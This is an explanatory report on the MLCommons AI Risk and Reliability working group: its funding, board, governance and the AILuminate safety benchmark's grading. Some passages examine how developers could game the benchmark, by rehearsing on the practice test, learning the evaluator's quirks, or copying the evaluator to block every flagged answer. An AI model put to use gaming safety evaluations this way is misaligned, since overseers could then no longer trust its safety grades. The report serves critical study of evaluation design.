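# The MLCommons AI Risk and Reliability Working Group as an Industry Safety-Standards Body

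## From hardware speed tests to a safety group, 2018 to April 2024

The AI Risk and Reliability working group is a committee of companies, academics and other experts that builds safety tests for AI systems. Its host, MLCommons (formally the MLCommons Association), is a non-profit industry consortium best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast hardware and software run AI workloads. The group started in October 2023 as the AI Safety working group. In December 2024 it released the AILuminate benchmark. AIwire's *MLCommons Launches AILuminate Benchmark to Measure Safety of LLMs* (2024) reported that AILuminate grades the safety of the most widely used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Some participating companies also build such models, so the group's standing depends heavily on who makes its decisions and how.

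A benchmark is a fixed test with fixed scoring rules that lets people compare systems. *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (Sinha and Croak, 2023) gives the example of a car maker that advertises a five-star safety rating. The rating is meaningful to buyers because rival cars undergo the same test.

### How rivals came to accept common rules

In early 2018, buyers of AI hardware had few published results from standard tests to compare. The Register's *Hooray for MLPerf, another AI benchmark competition backed by Google, Baidu, etc* (2018) noted that chip companies often promised dramatic speed-ups without disclosing specifications. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer, told the outlet that anyone making a multi-million-dollar hardware decision would prefer a product with published results on a standard test.

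By then Mattson and others were already building one. According to MLCommons, engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley first met in February 2018. In Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020), Mattson and two colleagues recalled that "everyone had doubts" about whether an industry standard was feasible. The group released MLPerf on 2 May 2018. The MLCommons announcement listed AMD, Baidu, Google, Intel, two hardware startups and five universities as backers. Nvidia was not on that list, but by December it had joined Google and Intel in the first published results.

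The results were acceptable partly for technical reasons. A chip can process training examples faster by using less precise arithmetic, but the model may then need more passes over the data to learn the same thing, so raw throughput is misleading. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that MLPerf instead times how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. Every company in the "closed" division trains a mathematically equivalent model so that results can be compared directly, while the "open" division allows new designs. MLPerf publishes submitters' code and logs. It gives no overall score, because no weighting of the separate tests would suit every buyer and vendors may skip some tests.

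Under MLPerf's written rules, in a version that covers its v4.0 training round, every submitting company has a representative on the committee that reviews the results. The committee aims for "grudging consensus". If that fails, each submitting organisation casts one vote, and people who have submitted nothing vote only to break a tie. The last tie-breaker is a random number generator. Companies may vote on objections to their own entries. The rules describe this as operating on "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest", on the grounds that competitors also sit on the committee. Deliberations are confidential, and a company can withdraw some or all of its results until about a week before publication.

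So a vendor risks little by entering, and its rivals have a strong incentive to catch its shortcuts. This design suits a speed contest, where one company's gain is another's loss, but it gives buyers no vote. It is less obviously suited to safety, where the developers on a committee might all prefer a lenient threshold.

### A business league that writes standards

Mattson's 2019 conference slides, *ML Benchmark Design Challenges*, announced a plan to house MLPerf in a new non-profit. By the time MLCommons launched on 3 December 2020, companies and researchers had submitted more than 2,000 MLPerf results. Its remit extended beyond benchmarks to public datasets and shared engineering practices. According to Clarke's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf*, the founding board included representatives of Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and one Harvard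 professor, Vijay Janapa Reddi.

MLCommons is a business league under American tax law, exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code. ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists this classification and notes that donors cannot deduct their gifts. The IRS, the US tax agency, defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest. Its activities must improve conditions across a whole line of business, and its earnings may not enrich any private individual. It may lobby on matters relevant to its purpose. MLCommons may also serve the public, but its duty as a business league is to an industry.

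Cooperation among competitors also carries antitrust risk, and MLCommons has taken the usual precaution of registering with the federal government. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) records one of its filings, which reported membership changes. In specified circumstances, the Act limits a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case against a registered venture to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

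MLCommons often uses the word "standard", which can mean two different things. A formal standard is one that a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has adopted. A consortium standard is a specification that an industry group has agreed, and it gains authority only through use. According to the standards-law guide *Part I*, standards from the international bodies carry the most formal weight, and World Trade Organization agreements give them preference over national standards in trade disputes and government procurement.

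Consortia dominate standards development in information technology, according to *What is a SSO*, a guide on the ConsortiumInfo site. The site's directory of such bodies includes an entry for *MLCommons Association* (2022). ASTM's *Technology, Standards and Today's SDOs* finds the technical processes of most consortia indistinguishable from those of accredited bodies. Certain approved organisations can also submit a finished specification to an ISO committee for an international vote. Vendors submitted results to MLPerf and buyers read them, and it became what Google called an "industry standard" without such a vote.

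### The founding of the safety group

On 26 October 2023 MLCommons announced an AI safety working group that would try to do for safety what MLPerf had done for speed. In a message to members, *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC*, executive director David Kanter (2023) thanked Mattson, by then president of MLCommons as well as a Google engineer, for spending nine months assembling the team. The announcement listed ten companies as initial participants: Anthropic, Coactive AI, Google, Inflection, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Qualcomm. It also named three academics, Percy Liang of Stanford, Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology and Bo Li of the University of Chicago. It did not specify what each company had committed to, although Google separately pledged money, datasets and expertise. Liang, Vanschoren and Mattson became the group's chairs.

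The group was open to researchers and engineers from industry and academia, and to experts from civil society and the public sector. It planned to test large language models first, beginning with open-source ones until the method was proven. The group started from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a model-testing framework that Liang's centre at Stanford had been developing for about two years. MLCommons planned to incorporate many of HELM's safety tests and expected several companies to contribute tests they had so far kept in-house.

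The announcement compared the intended scores to car safety ratings and Energy Star labels. The comparison describes the format well, since all of them reduce a technical result to something a shopper can read. It is a weaker guide to the scores' authority, because in the United States a federal road-safety agency issues the car ratings and Energy Star is also a government programme, whereas MLCommons is an association whose members include makers of the products to be rated.

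The group's page, MLCommons' *AI Safety Working Group*, sets out three aims for the benchmarks: to guide responsible development by giving engineers a common definition of "safer", to help consumers and corporate purchasers choose between systems, and to give governments a technically sound basis for regulation. Sinha and Croak put these uses in chronological order, with research first, purchasing once the tests had matured, and policy making eventually.

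For the first aim, the page cites MLPerf's genuine record. Mattson and colleagues found that the best results for 16-chip systems improved by an average of 1.3 times between two rounds six months apart, on unchanged hardware and despite higher quality targets. They attribute some of this to rule changes and much to better software. Speed tests use an agreed measure of time, but a safety benchmark needs somebody to decide which answers count as harmful and how many are tolerable. Engineers will then optimise for that decision.

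Four tasks followed from the aims:

- collect a pool of safety tests from diverse sources;
- define benchmarks for particular uses of AI, each drawing on some of those tests and summarising the results for non-experts;
- build a platform on which to register tests, run them and view the scores;
- set up governance.

On the last of these, the page commits the group to principles and policies, and to "initiate a broad multi-stakeholder process to ensure trustworthy decision making". The group should be held to this second promise, which goes well beyond MLPerf's arrangement, in which the companies under test settle disputes among themselves. But the promise is loosely worded, with no list of stakeholders, no deadline and no mention of whether anyone outside the industry would get a vote.

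More than 90 people from 40 organisations attended the working group's North American kick-off in December 2023, and a European kick-off followed at the Sorbonne in January 2024. In February, MLCommons joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had convened to work on measuring AI safety, and said the working group would lead its contribution. Membership gave the group a channel to the government's measurement experts but conferred no approval. MLCommons noted that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse them.

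The group also made its case to a wider technical audience in an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the role of benchmarks in assessing AI safety. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), which carries the group's April announcement, summarises the case that standard benchmarks establish common measurements and are one part of a larger safety ecosystem. This claim is more modest than the car-rating comparison suggests.

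### The version 0.5 trial

On 16 April 2024, less than six months after its founding, the group released a trial benchmark, version 0.5. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the paper describing it, lists about a hundred authors, including employees of seven of the ten companies in the founding announcement. It lists none from the other three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Inflection, the first two of which are among the most prominent chatbot developers. Authorship is an imperfect measure of involvement, however, since more than 100 people typically joined the weekly meetings.

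The trial covered only adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, in the cultural context of Western Europe and North America. The group had drawn up 13 hazard categories and wrote tests for seven, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate and suicide. The authors chose the categories. A few of them did most of the work over ten weeks, with input from the weekly meetings and from interviews with 12 civil society experts outside the group.

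The group produced the 43,090 prompts by inserting 725 short phrases into 32 templates. HELM's role had changed by this stage, as the prompts were new and the Stanford team mainly contributed the software that ran them.

The group tested 13 openly available models from 11 providers with the prompts and published the grades without the models' names. It said it withheld the names because the trial had numerous limitations and it did not want to draw attention to any single model's strengths or weaknesses. The paper warns that the benchmark "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems".

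The grading shows how much judgement had entered since MLPerf. Llama Guard, an automated classifier made by Meta, one of the participating companies, marked each response as unsafe or not. Three human annotators then checked a sample. Of 660 responses that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, the annotators' majority verdict upheld only 358. (It did much better on responses it had passed, and Vidgen and colleagues put its accuracy across the full set at 85.6 per cent.)

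Turning percentages into grades was harder still, and members put forward dozens of proposals. A model earned "low risk" on a hazard if no more than 0.1 per cent of its responses were unsafe. The group set all the other grades relative to a reference model, the least safe of three leading open models. MLPerf had no summary score by design, but the group gave each system an overall grade. It used the system's worst grade on any hazard so as not to overstate its safety. Five of the 13 systems were graded high risk, four moderate and four moderate-low.

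These numbers are now only of historical interest. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the builders of version 0.5 had identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for AILuminate.

The rules that came with the trial were a more lasting sign of the group's direction. Vidgen and colleagues name standards makers and regulators as one of three audiences, including ISO, NIST and the new government AI safety institutes. Anyone publishing results would have to accept terms of use, as MLPerf's submitters already did. The terms barred developers from training on the test prompts and from advertising a result after changing the tested system. MLCommons could enforce them by withholding its trademarks, publicly correcting the record or permanently banning a system.

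Version 0.5 was open, including its prompts, but the authors expected later versions to be less open because developers could tune their models to any test they could read. They acknowledged that hidden tests might somewhat reduce trust in the group. The options they were considering included delaying the release of prompts by perhaps six months and permanently withholding a random portion of them.

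## Who pays, who votes and who leads, 2024 to 2026

The plan to hide test prompts meant outsiders would have to trust more of the benchmark without being able to check it. Whether they should trust it depends partly on who funds and controls MLCommons. Companies hold most of its board seats and appear to provide most of its money. Anyone can join the working group, but joining does not give them a vote in the association.

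### A budget that leans on sponsors

MLCommons grew steadily until 2023. In 2024, its revenue nearly doubled and its expenses almost tripled, according to tax data that ProPublica compiled.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.37 million | $0.60 million | +$0.77 million |
| 2021 | $2.32 million | $1.37 million | +$0.95 million |
| 2022 | $2.99 million | $1.69 million | +$1.30 million |
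| 2023 | $4.14 million | $2.91 million | +$1.23 million |
| 2024 | $7.82 million | $8.17 million | −$0.35 million |

The series has no return for 2025. The 2024 deficit was small, and MLCommons still had net assets of $4.55 million, but that would cover less than seven months of spending at the new rate.

According to Siviq, a site that republishes non-profits' tax filings, sponsors provided $4.43 million of MLCommons' 2024 revenue, or about 57 per cent. Sponsors give money for particular efforts, on top of any membership dues. Dues made up $3.11 million, or about 40 per cent, and investment income made up the rest. Dues alone would have covered only 38 per cent of the year's expenses, so MLCommons could not have run at close to its 2024 size without sponsors.

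The return does not show how much of the sponsorship was for safety work. I think a good deal of it was, but the evidence is circumstantial.

The jump in spending came in the year MLCommons built version 1.0 of the safety benchmark. In MLCommons' project descriptions that June, safety was the only project credited with "dedicated support from industry sponsors". But sponsors pay for other work too. For example, a later fee table includes an $18,000-a-year sponsor membership for organisations interested only in automotive benchmarks.

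The return does not identify the sponsors either. MLCommons recorded their money as income from its services, reported no contributions and did not have to file a schedule of contributors. The best list comes from a 2024 progress update, in which MLCommons named Google, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm as the initial funders of version 1.0. All five were founding participants, as were Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which are not on the list of funders. Google and Microsoft make chatbots of the kind the benchmark grades, and sponsors can choose to have their systems graded.

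According to Sinha and Croak, the datasets Google pledged included an internal one on bias across languages and several published ones on stereotypes and human judgements of safety.

Mattson said in the 2024 update that the safety effort was working "at the pace of a startup" and would move towards a sustainable long-term model. MLCommons still asks for additional funding on its AILuminate page, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

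### An association without employees

MLCommons had no employees in 2024. About three-quarters of its spending, $6.24 million, went to outside consultants, including $2.73 million for engineering and $2.68 million for other programme work. A management company, Vital Technical Marketing, ran most of the meetings, helped with membership and handled all the finances. MLCommons spent at most $2,000 on lobbying.

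The nine directors were unpaid and each worked between one and three and a half hours a week. The return also shows no pay for the two senior managers, Rebecca Weiss and David Kanter, who worked 40 and 32 hours a week. The best-paid contractor was a company, Real World Insights, which received $568,435 for "ED service", presumably the work of an executive director. A speaker biography, AI User Conference's *David Kanter*, describes Kanter as the company's president. Organisations may lawfully pay for management this way, but the return's compensation lines do not show what the leaders earn.

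MLCommons also hired contractors to write prompts covering every hazard for version 1.0 of the benchmark, and it sought more through a public call. It has continued to rely on contractors. *MLPerf Principal Program Manager Role Open* (Kanter, 2026) advertised a senior post running the speed benchmarks as a contractor role.

### Who can buy a vote

Under the fee table in MLCommons' *Get Involved*, which dates from about spring 2025, a software company with 600 employees would pay $90,000 a year plus a one-time joining fee of $90,000. A consumer charity or government agency of the same size would pay the same. All three could take part in every working group, but only the company could vote, because it would be a general member and the other two would be observer members.

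The same divide applies to smaller organisations. Those with 10 to 499 employees pay $18,000 to join and $18,000 a year. University faculty are the main exception, because they join free as individuals and gain a vote after six months. Organisations with fewer than ten staff and other individuals can also join free if the board approves, but they cannot vote.

This rule matters more than the price because charities and public agencies, which might be expected to press for strict safety thresholds, cannot pay for a vote. An earlier table in MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, from late 2024, listed a large-organisation fee of $75,000. It did not distinguish between companies and non-profits, although it may have left the rule out. According to the 2025 page, fees will rise on 1 June 2025, but it is unclear whether $90,000 is the old price or the new one.

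Votes normally belong to organisations. In a call for candidates for the 2021 elections, Kanter explained that people are generally members because their employer is a member. Members elect the board and the working group chairs, and paying general members can stand for election.

The AI Risk and Reliability working group has no membership requirement, whereas the MLPerf training and inference groups admit only members and affiliates. According to the AI Risk and Reliability group's page, volunteers need no previous experience or education. The charity could therefore send an employee to the weekly meeting to argue about what counts as a hazardous answer without paying anything, but it would still have no vote on who chairs the group or sits on the board above it.

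### The board

In April 2024 members re-elected four directors for terms running to 2026. Kanter (2024), in *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*, listed their seats as one academic, two general and one for small organisations. None of these seats was reserved for civil society, government or buyers of AI systems.

The 2024 tax return lists the full board but not the directors' employers. Kanter's election notice names six of them. USENIX's *Carole-Jean Wu* lists Wu's employer as Meta, and Bristol Ideas' *Sally Doherty* identifies Doherty as chief marketing officer of Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips.

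| Director | Role in 2024 | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Mattson | President | Google |
| Carole-Jean Wu | Vice-president | Meta |
| Vijay Janapa Reddi | Vice-president | Harvard University |
| Ritika Borkar | Secretary | NVIDIA |
| Sally Doherty | Treasurer | Graphcore |
| Peter Baldwin | Director | Myrtle.ai |
| Ramesh Chukka | Director | Intel |
| James Goel | Director | Qualcomm |
| Peng Zhou | Director | Not established |

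At least seven of the nine worked for technology companies, and at least four of the five initial funders of version 1.0 had an employee on the board. An older MLCommons page, *Leadership*, mainly profiles chip designers and specialists in computer performance. Their expertise suited an association founded to run speed tests, but it is narrow for overseeing judgements about hate speech or suicide. Goel's background is closer to the association's newer ambitions, since it includes leading Qualcomm's AI standards group and chairing a technical committee at another industry consortium.

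MLCommons reported all nine directors as independent on its tax form. Broadly, the form defines directors as independent if MLCommons does not employ them, does not pay them more than $10,000 as contractors and has no reportable transactions with them or their families. An employee of a company that sponsors the safety benchmark and builds the models it grades can meet this test, because it concerns only dealings with MLCommons itself.

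The association has a conflict-of-interest policy. It told the IRS that it requires annual disclosures, monitors compliance and reminds signatories at the start of each official meeting to report any changes. The return does not reproduce the policy or list its signatories, so it is unclear whether the policy covers working-group chairs, or whether it treats a director as having a conflict when MLCommons grades a model made by the director's employer. MLCommons provides its governing documents and financial statements on written request.

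Other safeguards were missing in 2024. MLCommons reported that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its financial statements, and that it had no whistleblower or document-retention policy. An outside accountant prepared the tax return, and the executive director and finance committee reviewed it, but the full board did not receive a copy before filing. Federal tax law does not require these policies, but a whistleblower policy would be especially useful here because contractors may handle hidden prompts and unpublished results that matter commercially to the association's funders.

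### The change of executive director

On 26 June 2024 Mattson told members that Weiss would become interim executive director and that Kanter, who had held the post since MLCommons began, would become head of MLPerf. Weiss had spent the previous six months working on the safety effort as a Distinguished Fellow, after more than ten years at Mozilla building its data science function.

Mattson said MLCommons was restructuring because it had expanded from speed tests into datasets, medical AI and safety. The new structure was meant to support all of them while giving MLPerf its own leader. In a reply the same day, Kanter (2024) welcomed the chance to concentrate on MLPerf. The three messages contain no mention of a disagreement. As head of MLPerf, Kanter would still report directly to the board.

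The appointment put someone from the safety effort in charge of the whole association less than a year after the working group began. Weiss also kept a role in the effort, and the 2024 progress update listed Weiss as executive director and AI safety lead. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, has since listed Weiss as executive director without the word "interim".

### The working group under its new name

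The group was still called AI Safety in the 2024 progress update, but by late that year MLCommons was using the name AI Risk and Reliability. The group's current page, MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, gives no reason for the change. The new name is broader, since an AI system can be unreliable without being dangerous. It also suits later work on security and on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. MLCommons has also applied the name retrospectively, stating in its official history that the "AI Risk & Reliability working group" launched in 2023.

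In May 2026 two of the three founding chairs, Mattson and Joaquin Vanschoren, were still chairs, but Percy Liang was no longer listed. Mattson is also president of MLCommons, which hosts the group, and works for Google, which has funded the benchmark and develops the kind of models it grades.

The group's detailed work takes place in smaller teams called workstreams. In 2024 there were eight, including separate ones for defining hazards, writing prompts, grading results and protecting the test from cheating. The 2026 page lists four:

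- agents, led by Sean McGregor, Deepak Nathani and Lama Saouma;
- multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text, led by Ken Fricklas and Lora Aroyo;
- security, led by Goel, the Qualcomm director on the MLCommons board;
- scaling and analytics, led by James Ezick.

Aroyo was among the Google staff whom Sinha and Croak thanked in 2023, so sponsors' employees have led some of the technical work and sat on the board. The 2026 list does not include the separate workstreams for hazards and grading, which handled some of the most debatable questions. Their work may have moved elsewhere, but the page does not show who is now responsible for it.

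Participation is much wider than these leadership posts suggest. MLCommons lists more than 80 organisations whose people have collaborated in the group, up from the "over 50" contributors it reported in 2024. They include about 25 universities, several US national laboratories, NASA, the research institute RAND, consultancies such as Deloitte, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The list also includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta's research arm, Microsoft and OpenAI. It omits xAI, as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which are important developers of Chinese models. The list is a weak measure of influence because it is cumulative, and one employee who attended for a few months could presumably put an organisation on it.

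### How the group decides

MLPerf's preference for grudging consensus applies across the association. MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles* tells all its groups to favour grudging consensus over narrow votes, "especially for big decisions". According to slides that MLCommons prepared while it was being set up, working groups must also follow the association's bylaws and a Working Group Policy, have two co-chairs and keep high-level minutes.

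If MLPerf's reviewers cannot reach consensus, they can fall back on a vote of the companies that submitted results. Anyone can join the safety group, so it has no equally obvious set of voters, and a simple count of those present would favour whichever company sent the most employees. The group's page gives no rule for settling a deadlock, so much may depend on the chairs, who set the direction of discussion and are well placed to judge when the group has agreed.

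The governance principles the founders promised could have settled this. In May 2026 the group's page still listed them as a task, in the same words as in 2023, and showed no finished principles. Some narrower rules existed by then, such as terms for using the benchmark. But a charity or regulator that disagreed with a grading threshold could not have learned from the page who made the final decision or how to appeal.

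## The first public grades and the claim to neutrality, December 2024 to May 2025

The April 2024 trial had kept its models anonymous. On 4 December 2024 the working group published grades for named systems for the first time, covering 15 chatbot systems from seven developers. In its announcement, MLCommons said the new benchmark, AILuminate 1.0, provided a "scientific, independent analysis" of risk that companies could immediately use in their decisions.

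MLCommons called the analysis independent because none of the tested models had prior exposure to the prompts or access to the evaluator, the set of AI models used to judge the answers. These safeguards protect against cheating by developers but don't address who wrote the rules. The group that wrote them included experts from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which made six of the 15 systems. Of the four endorsements in the announcement, two came from working group members and a third from Microsoft, which had helped pay for the work.

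WIRED's launch report, *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, quoted a more detached observer, Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI models for misbehaviour. She welcomed the "scientific rigor" in general terms and called for inclusive methods of measurement, but did not judge how MLCommons had made its decisions. Most of the detailed criticism of the benchmark comes from the people who built it.

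According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, Mattson told the launch audience that the benchmark dealt with "AI product safety", meaning hazards to or from a product's users. The benchmark did not cover the possibility of models becoming deceptive or hard to control.

### The grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the results.

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
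| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic); Gemma 2 9B (Google); Phi 3.5 MoE (Microsoft) |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google); GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (OpenAI); Llama 3.1 405B and 8B (Meta); Phi 3.5 Mini (Microsoft); Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with output moderation (Mistral) |
| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without output moderation (Mistral) |
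| Poor | OLMo 7B (Allen Institute for AI) |

SiliconANGLE's *MLCommons releases new AILuminate benchmark for measuring AI model safety* (2024) reported that the two Claude models topped the list. They appeared first because they shared the best grade with two other systems and the list is alphabetical within each grade.

No commercial product received a Poor grade. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on version 1.0, explains that OLMo was a control. MLCommons chose it because it came from a trusted non-profit with open training data, and because it was older and less tuned for safety, so its result would show that the test was difficult.

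There is no public evidence that MLCommons favoured sponsors in its grading. Anthropic is not on the list of initial funders and none of its employees co-wrote the paper, yet both its systems received Very Good. Google and Microsoft, which were initial funders, each received one Very Good and one Good. Google's flagship Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than its much smaller Gemma 2. OpenAI and Meta, also not listed as initial funders, received only Good grades. Four systems from two funders are too few to rule out a slight bias.

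On 29 May 2025 MLCommons (2025) announced grades for an updated and larger set of models, and repeated its two claims about the prompts and the evaluator almost word for word. The announcement did not list the grades or name the models. Developers have long since replaced the systems graded in December 2024, so those results have little value to a buyer now, but MLCommons was still using the same grading scale in mid-2026.

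### Choosing the systems

For the launch, MLCommons selected the four vendors it considered of greatest public interest: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It added Mistral as the priority vendor for a French version, which then missed the launch. It also gave companies that sponsored the work the option of being included, which is most useful to a company that already expects a good grade. None of the other grounds that Ghosh and colleagues list applies to Microsoft, so it presumably used the sponsors' option. The other three initial funders had no system in the table.

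The vendors also helped choose which of their products MLCommons tested. MLCommons says in its FAQ that it worked with each vendor to identify one "cutting edge" model and one "accessible" or "value" model. This is a reasonable way to avoid testing obscure or outdated products, but it gives vendors some chance to steer the choice towards their safer models.

Grades also depended on configuration. Mistral's two models moved from Fair to Good when MLCommons ran them with the output filter that Mistral recommends. The table shows both versions, so a buyer can see the filter's effect. It shows Gemini 1.5 Pro only with an optional setting switched on, following Google's instructions, so it gives no grade for the model without that setting.

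In spring 2025 MLCommons announced a policy on which systems it would include in its benchmarking from then on. It said it had tried to balance giving developers notice and a practice test with keeping the results timely and broad. A standing policy is fairer than private conversations because rivals can at least expect the same treatment.

Developers could still opt out. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades for three systems and then, under the heading "Opt Out", names three more that met the requirements but do not appear in the results: xAI's Grok 3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama that NVIDIA had adapted. NVIDIA had helped pay for version 1.0, and the paper's first author works there.

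MLCommons says a company may be missing from the list because it prohibits benchmarking or because it asked MLCommons to omit its results, but does not say which reason applies to which company. Naming the missing companies is a safeguard because it shows readers that the list is incomplete, but they still cannot tell a company with a legal objection from one that disliked its grade.

### Hidden prompts and open rehearsals

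MLCommons had suppliers, rather than developers, write the test prompts. It considered more than 25 possible suppliers, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process without scoring. The three suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts, spread evenly across the hazards, which limited how much one supplier's habits could help or hurt a particular model.

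MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard category. One set is for practice, and the other is the official test. MLCommons keeps the official test and the exact make-up of the evaluator confidential.

The case for keeping the evaluator secret is strong. A developer with a copy could run it inside its own chatbot, block every answer it marked as a violation, and get a perfect score without making the product perfectly safe. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluator scores some developers' models more leniently than others. Ghosh and colleagues recognise this danger, and combined several models to prevent any single one from biasing the results towards its own developer's systems. They considered safety classifiers from Google, Meta and NVIDIA, among others, but outsiders do not know which models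 made the final panel.

The hidden prompts are also not fully secret, because MLCommons has to send them to the developer's servers to test a chatbot that runs there. It warns that prompts recorded there can easily end up in training data. It keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the test, and it compares scores on old and new ones. This is a good defence, although it would reveal a leak only after it had happened.

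MLCommons' *Technical Users* invites developers to keep using the practice test until their model is ready and then submit it for the official one. The online practice test uses the same private evaluator as the official test. Developers never hold the evaluator itself, so a claim that they lack access to it can still be literally true, but they can study how it classified thousands of their own model's individual answers.

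A developer might try 20 settings on the practice test and keep the one with the best score. Luck would account for part of that score, but much of that gain should disappear on the official test, which uses different prompts. Any advantage from learning the evaluator's quirks would remain, because the same evaluator marks both tests. MLCommons says it does not allow evaluation on demand, which should limit such learning. There appears to be no published measurement of how much rehearsal has raised AILuminate grades.

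### Who decides what counts as "Good"

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the benchmark's rules. For every grade except Excellent, MLCommons divides that score by the score of a reference system:

- Very Good means no more than half the reference's rate of violations;
- Good means between half and one and a half times the rate;
- Fair means between one and a half and three times the rate;
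- Poor means three times the rate or more.

If the reference gives violating answers to 1 per cent of the 12,000 official prompts, or 120 answers, Good covers 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, or about 60 to 180 violating answers. Fair extends to about 360. Excellent has a fixed limit of 0.1 per cent, which is 12 answers. If better reference models later lower the reference rate to 0.5 per cent, an unchanged chatbot with 150 violating answers falls from Good to Fair.

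MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. It defines accessible systems as those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In December 2024 Gemma 2 was the only small open model to receive Very Good, so the reference score probably came from the second-best model, which was from Microsoft, Meta or Mistral.

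The working group therefore only had to agree on a formula, not on how many harmful answers are tolerable. The number depends on how well small open models perform, so it is hard for any one company to negotiate, and the standard should rise as those models improve. But a grade of Good does not correspond to a fixed share of violating answers, and when the reference models do badly, the formula can allow a high rate. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, an anonymised draft run in Chinese, the band for Good on child sexual exploitation appears to run from 22.8 to 68.4 per cent violating answers. The draft was still in development and used practice prompts, so it is no guide to real Chinese chatbots.

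MLCommons explains "Good" in two ways on the same question-and-answer page, as a "competitive level of safety" given the state of the art and as the "minimum acceptable level of safety". The first description fits the formula, but the second is much harder to defend, because Ghosh and colleagues designed the reference to ensure that at least two accessible systems always earn Good or better. Those systems would count as minimally acceptable even if every available system were dangerous.

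The overall grade is also more forgiving than in the 2024 trial, when a system's overall grade was its worst grade on any hazard. Version 1.0 pools all the answers. With a reference rate of 1 per cent, a chatbot could fail 100 of the 1,000 prompts on child sexual exploitation, answer everything else safely and still be graded Good overall, with 0.83 per cent violations. The detailed report would show the weak category, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade would miss it.

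Measurement error makes the boundaries between grades even less clear. The builders tuned the evaluator to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a single result's margin of error can cover several grades. They expect the problem to be smaller when a system is compared with the reference models, because the evaluator makes the same kind of mistake on those. That is plausible if the error rates are similar across systems, but the paper does not report them for each developer.

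An appendix to the paper contains a checklist of possible failures and the safeguards adopted against them. Its claim that the evaluator reliably has a low rate of wrongly rejected answers contradicts the body of the paper. Two people identified only as "Peter and Kurt" affirmed the entries. The checklist was an early version of the method in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, so that work is not fully independent of AILuminate either.

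### The ban on unofficial results

A company may advertise the overall grade that MLCommons has published for its system if it states the version, language, exact system and date of retrieval. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any other results, including those from the small demonstration set that MLCommons releases under an open licence. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* are less strict, and allow anyone to publish a result that MLCommons has not reviewed as long as they mark it "unverified" and follow rules on timing and wording.

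The stricter rule sensibly prevents a developer from running the practice test ten times and advertising the best result, but it also applies to critics. If a researcher found that a chatbot graded "Good" gave harmful answers to a tenth of the practice prompts, reporting it would break the guidelines. MLCommons words the ban more narrowly in its questions and answers, saying that practice results may not appear "with MLCommons name and trademark". Under that wording, the researcher could perhaps publish without naming the test, but readers would then struggle to interpret the finding.

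The ban also doesn't prevent other kinds of selective reporting. A developer can still choose when to volunteer for the official test, and providers have been able to withhold results altogether. MLPerf's labelling rule would be a better model, at least for independent researchers. It would allow some misleading claims, but outsiders could contradict them with their own results.

Disputes over official grades go to MLCommons by email. Developers cannot see the prompts their systems failed, but MLCommons offers to investigate with them if an official grade differs significantly from a practice grade. A member of the public who thought a grade was too generous could also write to MLCommons, but would have much less evidence to offer.

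### The conflict-of-interest defence

In its own list of questions, MLCommons asks how it avoids conflicts of interest when AI vendors' employees help develop the benchmark. It replies that directors and officers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the organisation's interest. It concedes that any one test may favour one system over another, but cites the open process and outside prompt suppliers as protection. It adds that the industry broadly agrees that AI systems should not create undue risks, and that there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark". It also intends to analyse the results for fairness.

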